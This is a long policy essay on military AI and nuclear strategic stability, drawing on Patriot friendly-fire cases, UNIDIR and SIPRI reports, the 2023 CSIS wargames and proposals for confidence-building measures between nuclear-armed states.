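The best historical evidence comes from Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies objects in the sky using hand-written rules. It can recommend targets to a crew or, in its automatic mode, fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents:

- On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members.
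- A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that an air-defence radar was tracking the plane, and fired a missile at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile hurt nobody.
- On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 jet and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's rules for recognizing anti-radar missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it descended towards its base. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited,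 the software would probably have reclassified the target as its flight path changed.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a safeguard contributed to the third incident. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

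The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but it had so few real targets that two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Most alarms from early-warning systems are false for the same reason. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control.

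These incidents support UNIDIR's account of how accidents happen in complex systems, but they are not evidence about machine learning, because Patriot's rule-based system did not use it.

### Why a human teammate may not be enough

Many proposals for safer autonomous weapons pair a machine that processes information quickly with a person who understands the wider situation and steps in when something goes wrong. In its 2016 paper, UNIDIR doubted that this would be enough. Aerospace research had found that automation can make the human's job harder, because the operator does less routine work but must still notice the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

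According to the paper, surprises are likely when a machine acts without a fresh instruction, its operator doesn't fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could easily meet all three conditions. UNIDIR also warned that operators could become scapegoats for systems they had no realistic chance of understanding.

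The Tornado incident fits this argument, since the Patriot crew were free to hold their fire but lacked the time and information to know they should. Stanislav Petrov did better in 1983, partly because he knew his system's weaknesses. He was also not the target, whereas the Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for their own radar and could kill them if they waited. A person is a less effective safeguard when waiting is dangerous, as it often is in combat.

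### When algorithms collide or an enemy gets in

Diplomats discuss cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate UN groups that have almost no experts in common. In a 2017 UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard argued that cyber operations and autonomous weapons could combine to cause accidents that neither group was considering.

Two systems that both work correctly can together produce a result nobody wants. Vignard gives the example of a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40. Two online booksellers used software to set their prices, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed. One program kept its price just below its competitor's, while the other stayed about 27 per cent above. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $40 book passes $23 million in 56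 rounds.

Vignard thought competing military systems could escalate much as the booksellers' prices did and cause a "flash conflict". The comparison shows that this kind of loop can occur without a malfunction, but the two cases differ in important ways. An exchange of missiles is limited by the number in each battery, whereas a price can keep rising. The damage from a missile strike on a ship also can't be reversed the way a bookseller can correct a price.

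An enemy could also deliberately cause an accident by breaking into a weapon's software or deceiving its sensors. Vignard cites a 2014 review of American weapons that found significant weaknesses in nearly every system tested. A flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every weapon of the same type. An armed force can reduce this risk by buying systems with different software, but those systems may interact in ways nobody has tested.

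Operators may also struggle to recognize an attack. In 2016, AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts called non-human but that turned out to be good. Vignard argued that people who get used to clever surprises from a machine are less able to treat surprising behaviour as a sign that something has gone wrong. After a serious incident, a military might have to ground a whole class of weapons while it worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or sabotage.

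### Swarms that nobody steers

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate to carry out a shared task. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), another UNIDIR report, is based on published research, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts, because no military swarm was yet operational. In one 2016 test, a combat aircraft released 103 small drones.

No operator can steer every robot in a large swarm individually, so people give orders to the swarm as a whole and software divides up the work. The robots coordinate by, for example, following a leader or voting. Each robot may follow simple rules, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting the group's behaviour from those rules. A swarm could therefore surprise its commander even if every robot worked perfectly.

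The way a commander controls a swarm affects how predictable it is. A swarm is easier to predict if orders go through one robot that directs the others, but an enemy can cripple it by destroying that robot. If the commander sets only a goal and lets the robots decide how to reach it, the swarm can reassign tasks after losses but is harder to predict. A library of pre-programmed behaviours reduces this trade-off, but only in situations the programmers anticipated. The researchers based these comparisons on judgement rather than measurement.

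The more resilient swarm design is also the less predictable one. This trade-off matters for stability because a capable enemy will jam radios and attack the robots that direct the swarm, which gives an armed force preparing to fight such an enemy a strong reason to choose the resilient design. Swarms may therefore be hardest to predict in a war between major powers, when an unexpected attack could do the most damage.

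### Predictable is not the same as understandable

UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel, distinguishes predictability from understandability, which diplomats often treated as the same. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can follow. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, said that governments had not settled what the two terms meant for military AI or how to measure them.

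A weapon can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. If an image-recognition program identifies tanks correctly in thousands of tests but nobody can explain how, it is predictable, at least in similar conditions, but not understandable. Patriot was understandable but unpredictable in 2003. Engineers could read every rule in its software, yet nobody foresaw that a Tornado coming in to land would match the rules for a missile.

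Spazian and colleagues add that both qualities depend on how well the operator knows the system and how complicated its surroundings are, as well as on the machine itself. A weapon that is predictable over an empty sea may therefore not be predictable over a city. In 2015 UNIDIR reported that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea, because the sea is relatively uncluttered.

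*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* (2020), a summary of Holland Michel's study, lists five recommendations, including standard measures for grading predictability and understandability and research into how much of each a given use requires. Such measures would help a government choose between weapons, but a grade from a test range could be misleading if the weapon is used in a different environment.

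### Failures that are certain but unforeseeable

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) focused on the sensor data that autonomous weapons must act on. These data may be incomplete, of poor quality, false, or unlike the data used to build and test the weapon. Wars produce all of these problems, and enemies create some of them deliberately. He concluded that failures are inevitable but that nobody can anticipate each one, and called them "known unknowns".

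Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the report, gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. Such an accident might happen as follows:

1. Engineers train a program to find people by their heat, using images from a desert test range.
2. On the range, almost every warm object of a certain size is a person, so the program learns to treat such objects as people.
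3. The army uses the program in a city in winter, where several radiators stand close together inside a building.
4. The program reports a group of people. The soldiers see its conclusion but not the raw heat readings.
5. They have no reason to doubt it, because this error never appeared in testing, and they attack the building.

More testing may do little to reduce an autonomous weapon's failure rate if the failures come from many rare faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has 500 hidden faults and each causes a failure in one mission out of 100,000. Together they cause a failure about once every 200 missions. In 1,000 test missions, the engineers will see about five failures, most likely from five different faults. If they fix all five, 495 faults remain, and the weapon still fails about once every 200 missions. The engineers can then predict roughly how often it will fail,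 but not when or how. Testing would improve a weapon with a few common faults much faster.

This makes responsibility hard to assign. As Spazian and colleagues explain, a commander may not be to blame for a specific fault that no test revealed. But everyone knew the weapon would fail somehow, so the harm was not wholly unexpected.

These failures are less mysterious than the term "known unknowns" can make them sound. If the first unit to encounter a fault reports it and engineers can correct the software, the fault need not surprise other units. How often an accident recurs therefore depends partly on how well an armed force learns from earlier ones.

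### What later failures have shown

Self-driving cars are the closest civilian test of these ideas, because they use machine learning in public places and can kill people. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that weapons will have similar problems, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until certain conditions arise.

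An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how this can happen. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safe. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change the software, and regulators published the details. Militaries do not share their performance problems in this way, so other forces may have to discover the same faults themselves.

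There is less public evidence from weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats poorer performance in unfamiliar surroundings as a risk already visible in deployed systems. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* still warned in 2025 that poor or biased data could lead to unpredictable harm.

According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that the country was training targeting models on real battlefield data. Such data, which a country at peace lacks, should reduce errors caused by unfamiliar surroundings, at least until the front moves or Russia changes its camouflage.

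Broader training can also create new weaknesses. Popular Science reports that researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. The program had learned from captioned pictures on the internet and could read text, which a simpler program could not. Today's models have learned far more about the world than the systems UNIDIR studied, so they should recognize more unusual scenes, but an enemy also has more ways to mislead them.

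The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may also have involved stale data and over-reliance on AI, though its cause is disputed. It happened in a war already under way, so it is not evidence about escalation.

### From an accident to a war

UNIDIR's papers mention escalation but rarely explain it. The 2016 paper lists "unintended escalation in a crisis" as one possible result of a failure, alongside friendly fire and civilian deaths, but does not elaborate. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the programme for the event at which Borrie spoke, lists strategic and unintentional risks as separate subjects that had both received little attention. UNIDIR's 2017 primer on definitions gives strategic stability one short entry in a list of concerns. Spazian and colleagues summarized the whole series in 2021 under six headings, on matters such as human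 control, ethics and legal reviews, but none was about escalation.

The series supported negotiations on humanitarian harm, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a fault in the papers, and later writers have not filled it. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that military AI systems could cause accidental escalation if they fail or an enemy hacks them, but says little about how a failure or hack would lead to escalation.

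An accident can start or widen a war only if it harms a rival, not just the weapon's own side or a bystander. The rival must then believe the attack was deliberate, or feel unable to let it pass, and respond with force. If each of these three steps had a one in five chance, only one accident in 125 would lead to retaliation. In a crisis, each step might have a three in five chance, and about one accident in five would lead to retaliation. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a malfunction that might be harmless at other times could be disastrous in a crisis.

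The Patriot incidents did not escalate because Britain was an ally of the United States and had no reason to think the attack was deliberate. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, discusses Patriot alongside the shooting down of three airliners, two of which involved states in open confrontation.

In 1988, while American and Iranian forces were fighting at sea, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate. Iran did not retaliate militarily at the time, and within weeks it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Tehran feared the United States was about to enter the war.

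In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. The crew were expecting an American attack and mistook the plane for a missile. The accident resulted from the crisis and did not make it worse.

The closest case between nuclear-armed rivals came on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, even though India took two days to admit the mistake publicly.

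Governments have gone through some very serious accidents without escalating, which is evidence that escalation is not the natural result of a malfunction, though they may not always show such restraint. Stray German bombs that fell on London in 1940 helped to bring about the Blitz. At the time, both sides were already at war and had bombers ready to respond.

Autonomous weapons could also cause accidents unlike these cases. Pakistan could risk waiting after one missile. If a software fault sent 50 armed drones across the border at once, they would look like an attack, and Pakistan would have to decide what to do while they were still in the air. India might truthfully say it had lost control of them, but it might not know why. To prove it, India would probably have to hand over the drones' software and records, which would show Pakistan how they choose their targets.

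## Fear of a rival's AI and the differences between regions

Governments have to guess what a rival's military AI programme can do now and what it might do in ten years, because looking at a weapon such as a drone doesn't show what its software can do. Researchers at RAND and SIPRI argued that these guesses could upset strategic stability even if the AI didn't work yet or never did.

### Reacting to AI that does not work yet

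Geist and Lohn wrote that a system for tracking missile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". One reason is that nuclear forces take so long to build. In an invented example, a state has 100 missiles and expects a first strike to destroy 90 of them and missile defences to stop half of the remaining ten, so five would reach their targets. If the rival's AI raised the share destroyed in the first strike from 90 to 95 per cent, only two or three would get through, and the state would need 200 missiles to get back to five. A government that waits for proof that the AI works could spend years without a reliable deterrent, so it has a reason to start building now. Its rival would then see it double its arsenal in response, even if the AI never worked.

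Boulanin and colleagues added that AI is especially easy to misjudge because, like electricity, it can improve almost any part of an armed force. They listed five things a frightened nuclear-armed state might do:

- Join a race to develop military AI, perhaps fielding systems before testing them properly.
- Expand or modernize its nuclear arsenal.
- Loosen its policy on when it would use nuclear weapons.
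- Keep its nuclear weapons on higher alert.
- Automate its decision to launch.

Specialists do have such fears. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a later SIPRI study, cite a 2018 paper in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers, which would threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. Su and colleagues also describe a 2024 paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which Christenson argued for putting some American long-range missiles on trucks, because AI and better sensors might expose the country's submarines. Eli Sanchez's study of submarine detection gives little support to this fear. Christenson's paper was only a proposal, but it is the kind of reaction Geist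 and Lohn had in mind.

### How much of Poseidon and Sarmat is due to AI

Geist and Lohn's leading example was Status-6, the nuclear-powered underwater drone now known as Poseidon. According to a slide shown on Russian television in 2015, it had a range of 10,000 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. Travelling that far would take more than two days even at top speed, so Poseidon is better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack.

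Fear of AI does not explain why Russia wanted Poseidon, an underwater drone that uses AI. Geist and Lohn attributed it to American missile defences and counterforce weapons. The design points mainly to the defences, because travelling underwater lets the drone avoid interceptors but does not make the submarine that launches it harder to find. The drone needs AI because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so it has to find its own way past American defences. Geist and Lohn thought only recent progress in AI had made this possible.

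Boulanin and colleagues suggested that American advances in AI could be among Russia's reasons for developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered drone. In late 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through AI, autonomy and other new technology. Boulanin and colleagues cited a report by the analysts Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska that Russia meant to respond by relying more on nuclear weapons, as the United States had done in the 1950s to offset larger Soviet forces. But Russian television showed the slide of Poseidon only a year after the American announcement. Such a drone takes longer than that to design, so work on it must have begun before the strategy was announced.

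Sarmat, Russia's large silo-based missile, is more plausibly a reaction to AI. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia returned to silos because it worried about American threats to its mobile missiles, which AI could make easier to find. However, Russia had begun developing Sarmat by about 2011, before deep learning attracted much attention, and it has kept building mobile missiles too. When Vladimir Putin presented Sarmat and the underwater drone in March 2018, he called Russia's new weapons a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but his explanation fits the dates.

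Missile defence therefore probably explains most of Poseidon and much of Sarmat, although planners may not separate the threat of missile defence from that of better tracking. In the example of 100 missiles, defences that stopped three-quarters of the surviving missiles instead of half would weaken retaliation exactly as much as better tracking. The Russian weapons also support Geist and Lohn's general argument, though they have little to do with AI. American missile defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack, but Russia still built weapons to get around them.

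### What worried experts in each region

SIPRI's three regional volumes examined who might have such fears, and why.

Boulanin and colleagues' Euro-Atlantic volume had 14 contributors, and several of its essays returned to problems from the Cold War. John Borrie, for example, wrote about early automation in nuclear forces and wanted states to keep warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the link between them. Jean-Marc Rickli worried that AI-equipped sea drones could end the assumption that missile submarines are safe from a first strike. Naval specialists disagreed, and Gates described "extreme scepticism" about the idea in the *RUSI Journal* in 2016. SIPRI's final report found the sceptics right about the open ocean, but accepted that drones could watch the narrow waters some submarines have to pass through. This matters most to countries with few missile submarines,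 such as China, France, India and Britain.

One workshop participant imagined how a sea drone could set off a crisis in the Euro-Atlantic region:

1. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, which could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
2. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert.
3. American intelligence notices, and the United States raises its own alert level.
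4. The object is in fact a surveillance drone belonging to an American ally, which has lost control of it and told nobody.

An American participant expected drones to cause more minor confrontations but not more escalation. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with little damage to relations. In that case, both governments knew what the drone was and who owned it.

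SIPRI's East Asian volume, edited by Lora Saalman, contains essays by experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States. The contributors were more concerned with inequality between states. Many of them thought AI could let a weaker state make up for a smaller arsenal, but they also feared that it would help the strongest state pull further ahead. Some East Asian experts saw an advantage in machines that decide by objective criteria and avoid human error, whereas Borrie wanted people to stand between the warning and the launch.

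The two sides may disagree because they fear different mistakes. Western writers often begin with Stanislav Petrov and the danger of a false alarm. Su and colleagues also describe the fear of a false negative, in which a warning system misses a fast or stealthy attack, and they cite a 2018 article by Saalman that found this fear in China. A government afraid of false alarms will want people to check the machine, while one afraid of missing an attack may want more automation.

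Saalman also thought national assumptions could end up in software. American officials believed that Russia planned to escalate a conflict in order to end it, and this belief seems to have contributed to their decision to add low-yield nuclear weapons. China feared a precise American strike on its command systems and arsenal, and its interest in drone swarms seemed to reflect that fear. If programmers build such beliefs into an algorithm, its users may mistake them for neutral analysis.

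In the same volume, Cai Cuihong argued for moving from nuclear strategic stability to a broader "complex strategic stability", and listed psychological anxiety as one of AI's effects. SIPRI's final report kept to a narrow, nuclear definition of strategic stability. Chinese experts still tend to take the broader view. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) writes that China's strategists remain concerned about "cross-domain entanglement", meaning that trouble in one area, such as space or cyberspace, can spread to others.

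The third volume, edited by Petr Topychkanov, covered South Asia. In SIPRI's workshops, experts did not expect drones to cause nuclear escalation between India and Pakistan soon, since both countries were only beginning to acquire armed ones. The two had also shown restraint in February 2019, when a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and each country then launched airstrikes on the other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of its nuclear weapons. A Pakistani participant thought that in a much worse crisis Pakistan would be more likely than India to escalate by mistake. Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker, and unlike India it has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons first.

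Indian and Pakistani participants worried more about disinformation. A militant group such as Jaish-e-Mohammed might spread fake videos to start a crisis, and only one government would have to believe them. Other participants doubted that such a group had the skill. Making a convincing fake took expertise and data in 2020, but cheap tools now automate most of the process, so this objection is now much weaker. More recently, the Indian nuclear strategist Sethi (2026) listed four ways AI could weaken deterrence and put fears about the survival of second-strike forces first.

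### AI in the hands of stronger and weaker states

From these regional discussions, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on stability depends on who uses it. If the stronger of two rivals uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, the weaker one may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, which would reduce stability. The weaker rival may restore the balance by using AI to improve its own forces. Between evenly matched rivals, AI may do little harm and could even help by giving both sides more confidence in a crisis.

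The state with 100 missiles, for example, might use AI to hide them better. If a first strike then destroyed 80 instead of 90, ten would get through in retaliation instead of five, even though the state had built no new missiles.

A weaker state can also use AI in ways that make a crisis more dangerous. Poseidon improves Russia's ability to retaliate, but it also puts a nuclear warhead on a drone that Russia would struggle to contact. Michael Horowitz, Lora Saalman and the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial, writing in separate volumes, all thought that an insecure state might accept the risks of nuclear-armed drones to strengthen its deterrent.

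Many states are also stronger than one rival and weaker than another. India has a smaller arsenal than China and stronger conventional forces than Pakistan. AI that made India feel safer against China could alarm Pakistan, even if India never meant to use it there. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that their calculation becomes harder when more than two states are involved, and few nuclear-armed states have only one rival.

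The workshop participants also concluded that AI alone was unlikely to trigger nuclear use. This is probably right, but it is a weak claim because wars seldom have a single cause. They thought a state was unlikely to raise its nuclear alert level because of AI unless relations were already deteriorating badly. That leaves open how much AI would add to the danger in such a period.

### What SIPRI's researchers had changed their minds about by 2025

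In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues expected advances in machine learning and autonomy to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities, but this happened sooner. According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine used AI-guided drones on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, and damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Ukraine was the weaker side, but it had no nuclear weapons, so it could not use AI to restore a nuclear balance in the way Boulanin and colleagues had described. Instead, its drones weakened part of a much stronger state's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that even real damage to such forces need not lead to nuclear escalation, at least when most of them survive.

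India's use of BrahMos cruise missiles in May 2025 is closer to the original rule. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and that one strike hit Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile's speed and the short distance would have created that pressure whatever guidance it used. But Su and colleagues think the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI to react faster.

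In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, June 2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer turned from AI inside nuclear forces to AI in the rest of the military, concentrating on decision-support systems and on conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. They also shifted weight from which of two rivals is stronger to how large and varied each arsenal is. They expected big, diverse arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as India's, Pakistan's and North Korea's, might become more exposed.

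By late 2026, nuclear-armed states had done several of the things Boulanin and colleagues listed in 2020, but AI was seldom clearly the reason.

| Predicted reaction | What states have done | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race to develop military AI | China, France, India, Russia, Britain and the United States had all published ambitious plans by 2020 | Direct |
| More or newer nuclear weapons | China is expanding its arsenal, Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads, and France announced an increase in March 2026 | One of several reasons for China and Pakistan; France cited European security |
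| Looser policy on nuclear use | In November 2024 Russia put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as grounds for nuclear use | Some of the drones attacking Russia used AI |
| Higher alert | American officials say China may be preparing to launch on warning of an attack; some analysts say the same of India | No direct link so far |
| Automated launch | No confirmed new case | None |

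China is the most important example, and the hardest to interpret. Chernavskikh and Palayer think its build-up is probably driven partly by fear of advanced American conventional weapons, which China expects to become more autonomous. Even without AI, China would have reasons to build more missiles, including American missile defences and its ambition to match the other great powers. The public record does not show how much each motive contributes.

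### The CSIS games of 2023

Unlike such cases, an experiment can change what people know about a rival's AI while keeping everything else the same. CSIS tried this in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power allied to a small country called Orange. Purple, another nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing, with one exception. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had adopted AI. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a script, so it escalated whatever the players did:

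1. In the first round, a crisis began between Purple and Orange. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure.
2. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's troops and four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and a part of Purple's military network to attack.
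3. In the third, Purple launched large conventional attacks on both allies. It hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

In the second and third rounds, players also rated how far their response might lead Purple to escalate, on a scale from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians.

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
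|---|---|---|---|
| Types of response, round 1 | Usually a mixture | Usually a mixture | No |
| Severity of responses, round 1 | 10 at the mildest of six levels, 14 at level three | 4 at the mildest level, 23 at level three | No |
| Preferred target in Purple's network | Decision-making and data processing | Weapons | No |
| Expected retaliation, round 2 | Limited conventional strikes | Limited conventional strikes | No |
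| Expected retaliation, round 3 | Conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces | No |
| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Harsher, but still conventional | Yes |

Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do wanted to compensate by striking harder, which they hoped would stop the war from growing. Those who knew more tried to leave Purple a way out. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it, and that the results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

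The CSIS games could not show whether the mere presence of AI makes players more aggressive, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The games compared known AI with unknown AI, so if AI had made both groups equally more aggressive, the results would not have shown it. CSIS suggested adding a group whose rival had no AI.

The sample was also too small to rule out an important difference in nuclear risk. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a statistical test will usually miss all but very large effects. For example, if 30 per cent of one group had expected a nuclear attack, the test would have had a four in five chance of detecting a difference only if about 80 per cent of the other group had expected one. CSIS's finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of a rival's AI does not matter.

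The harsher response in the third round also calls for caution. CSIS made six main comparisons and found one significant difference. If there were no real differences, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The players also talked to each other before choosing, so one persuasive person could have swayed everyone in a room. Still, the result fits the fear RAND and SIPRI described, that a state will react badly to what it cannot see. A larger experiment could test it cheaply.

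### SIPRI's four measures

If uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders more aggressive, governments could reduce the danger by telling each other more. This was the main idea behind the recommendations that Boulanin and colleagues made in 2020. They proposed four steps:

1. Raise awareness, so that officials, companies and researchers share a vocabulary and a realistic view of the risks.
2. Increase transparency, for example by publishing military AI policies, describing research projects and explaining how AI fits into plans for nuclear forces.
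3. Work together on shared problems, such as how to test machine-learning systems or identify an unknown underwater drone.
4. Agree on limits, possibly including a ban on fully automated nuclear launch.

Many of these are confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to reassure each other without necessarily limiting their weapons. Boulanin and colleagues preferred them because governments can agree on them faster than on a treaty. They also wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but some Russian and American workshop participants opposed this.

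Verification is the main difficulty. Inspectors would have to read a launch system's code to check that it has no automatic mode, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. States would more readily publish a policy, but a policy is easier to fake. The better-informed players in the CSIS games received an estimate from their own intelligence service, and they might have been less willing to believe a statement from Purple.

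AI could make some verification easier. Boulanin and colleagues described programs that search satellite images for undeclared nuclear activity or pick out nuclear tests in seismic data. One group at RAND's workshops suggested that a future AI could monitor a treaty and rule on violations without human input. Each state would have to trust a program that its rivals might have learned to fool. Some AI researchers at the workshops proposed controlling AI through the small number of factories that make advanced chips, though many other participants were sceptical.

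### What became of the proposals by late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on awareness. They have held international summits on military AI, and several have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2025 China published its first arms control white paper with a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang takes this as a sign that Beijing will be more active on these subjects.

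States have made less progress on transparency. Su and colleagues found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, and that states that promised human control rarely explained which actions it covered. In March 2025, another SIPRI paper pointed out that there had been no discussion of effective governance, even though reducing nuclear risk is in every state's interest. There are no binding limits on AI in nuclear forces.

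Ordinary arms control has meanwhile collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House blames the failure to extend it on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. In May 2026 the five-yearly conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document. States that no longer give each other reliable counts of their missiles are unlikely to let each other inspect their software.

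In November 2026 Perry World House announced a project to find smaller agreements that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Perry World House doubts that treaties designed for two superpowers can work for three, but sees AI as one of the more promising subjects for cooperation, because concern about AI safety already gives governments a reason to talk. Much of the technology comes from private companies whose testing standards are partly public, so governments could refer to those standards in an agreement without revealing secret programmes. This would help with ordinary reliability testing, but companies do not publish tests of how a targeting system behaves when a nuclear-armed enemy tries to deceive it.

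Measures are easiest to check when they concern what machines do rather than how their software works. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend military hotlines and advance notification, and Boulanin and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that states announce exercises and tests that others might misread. In the Murmansk scenario, NATO could have warned Russia that an ally was operating a surveillance drone nearby, then reported losing contact with it. Russia would still have had to decide whether to believe the message, but it could have looked for one drone in the area NATO had named before putting its forces on alert.
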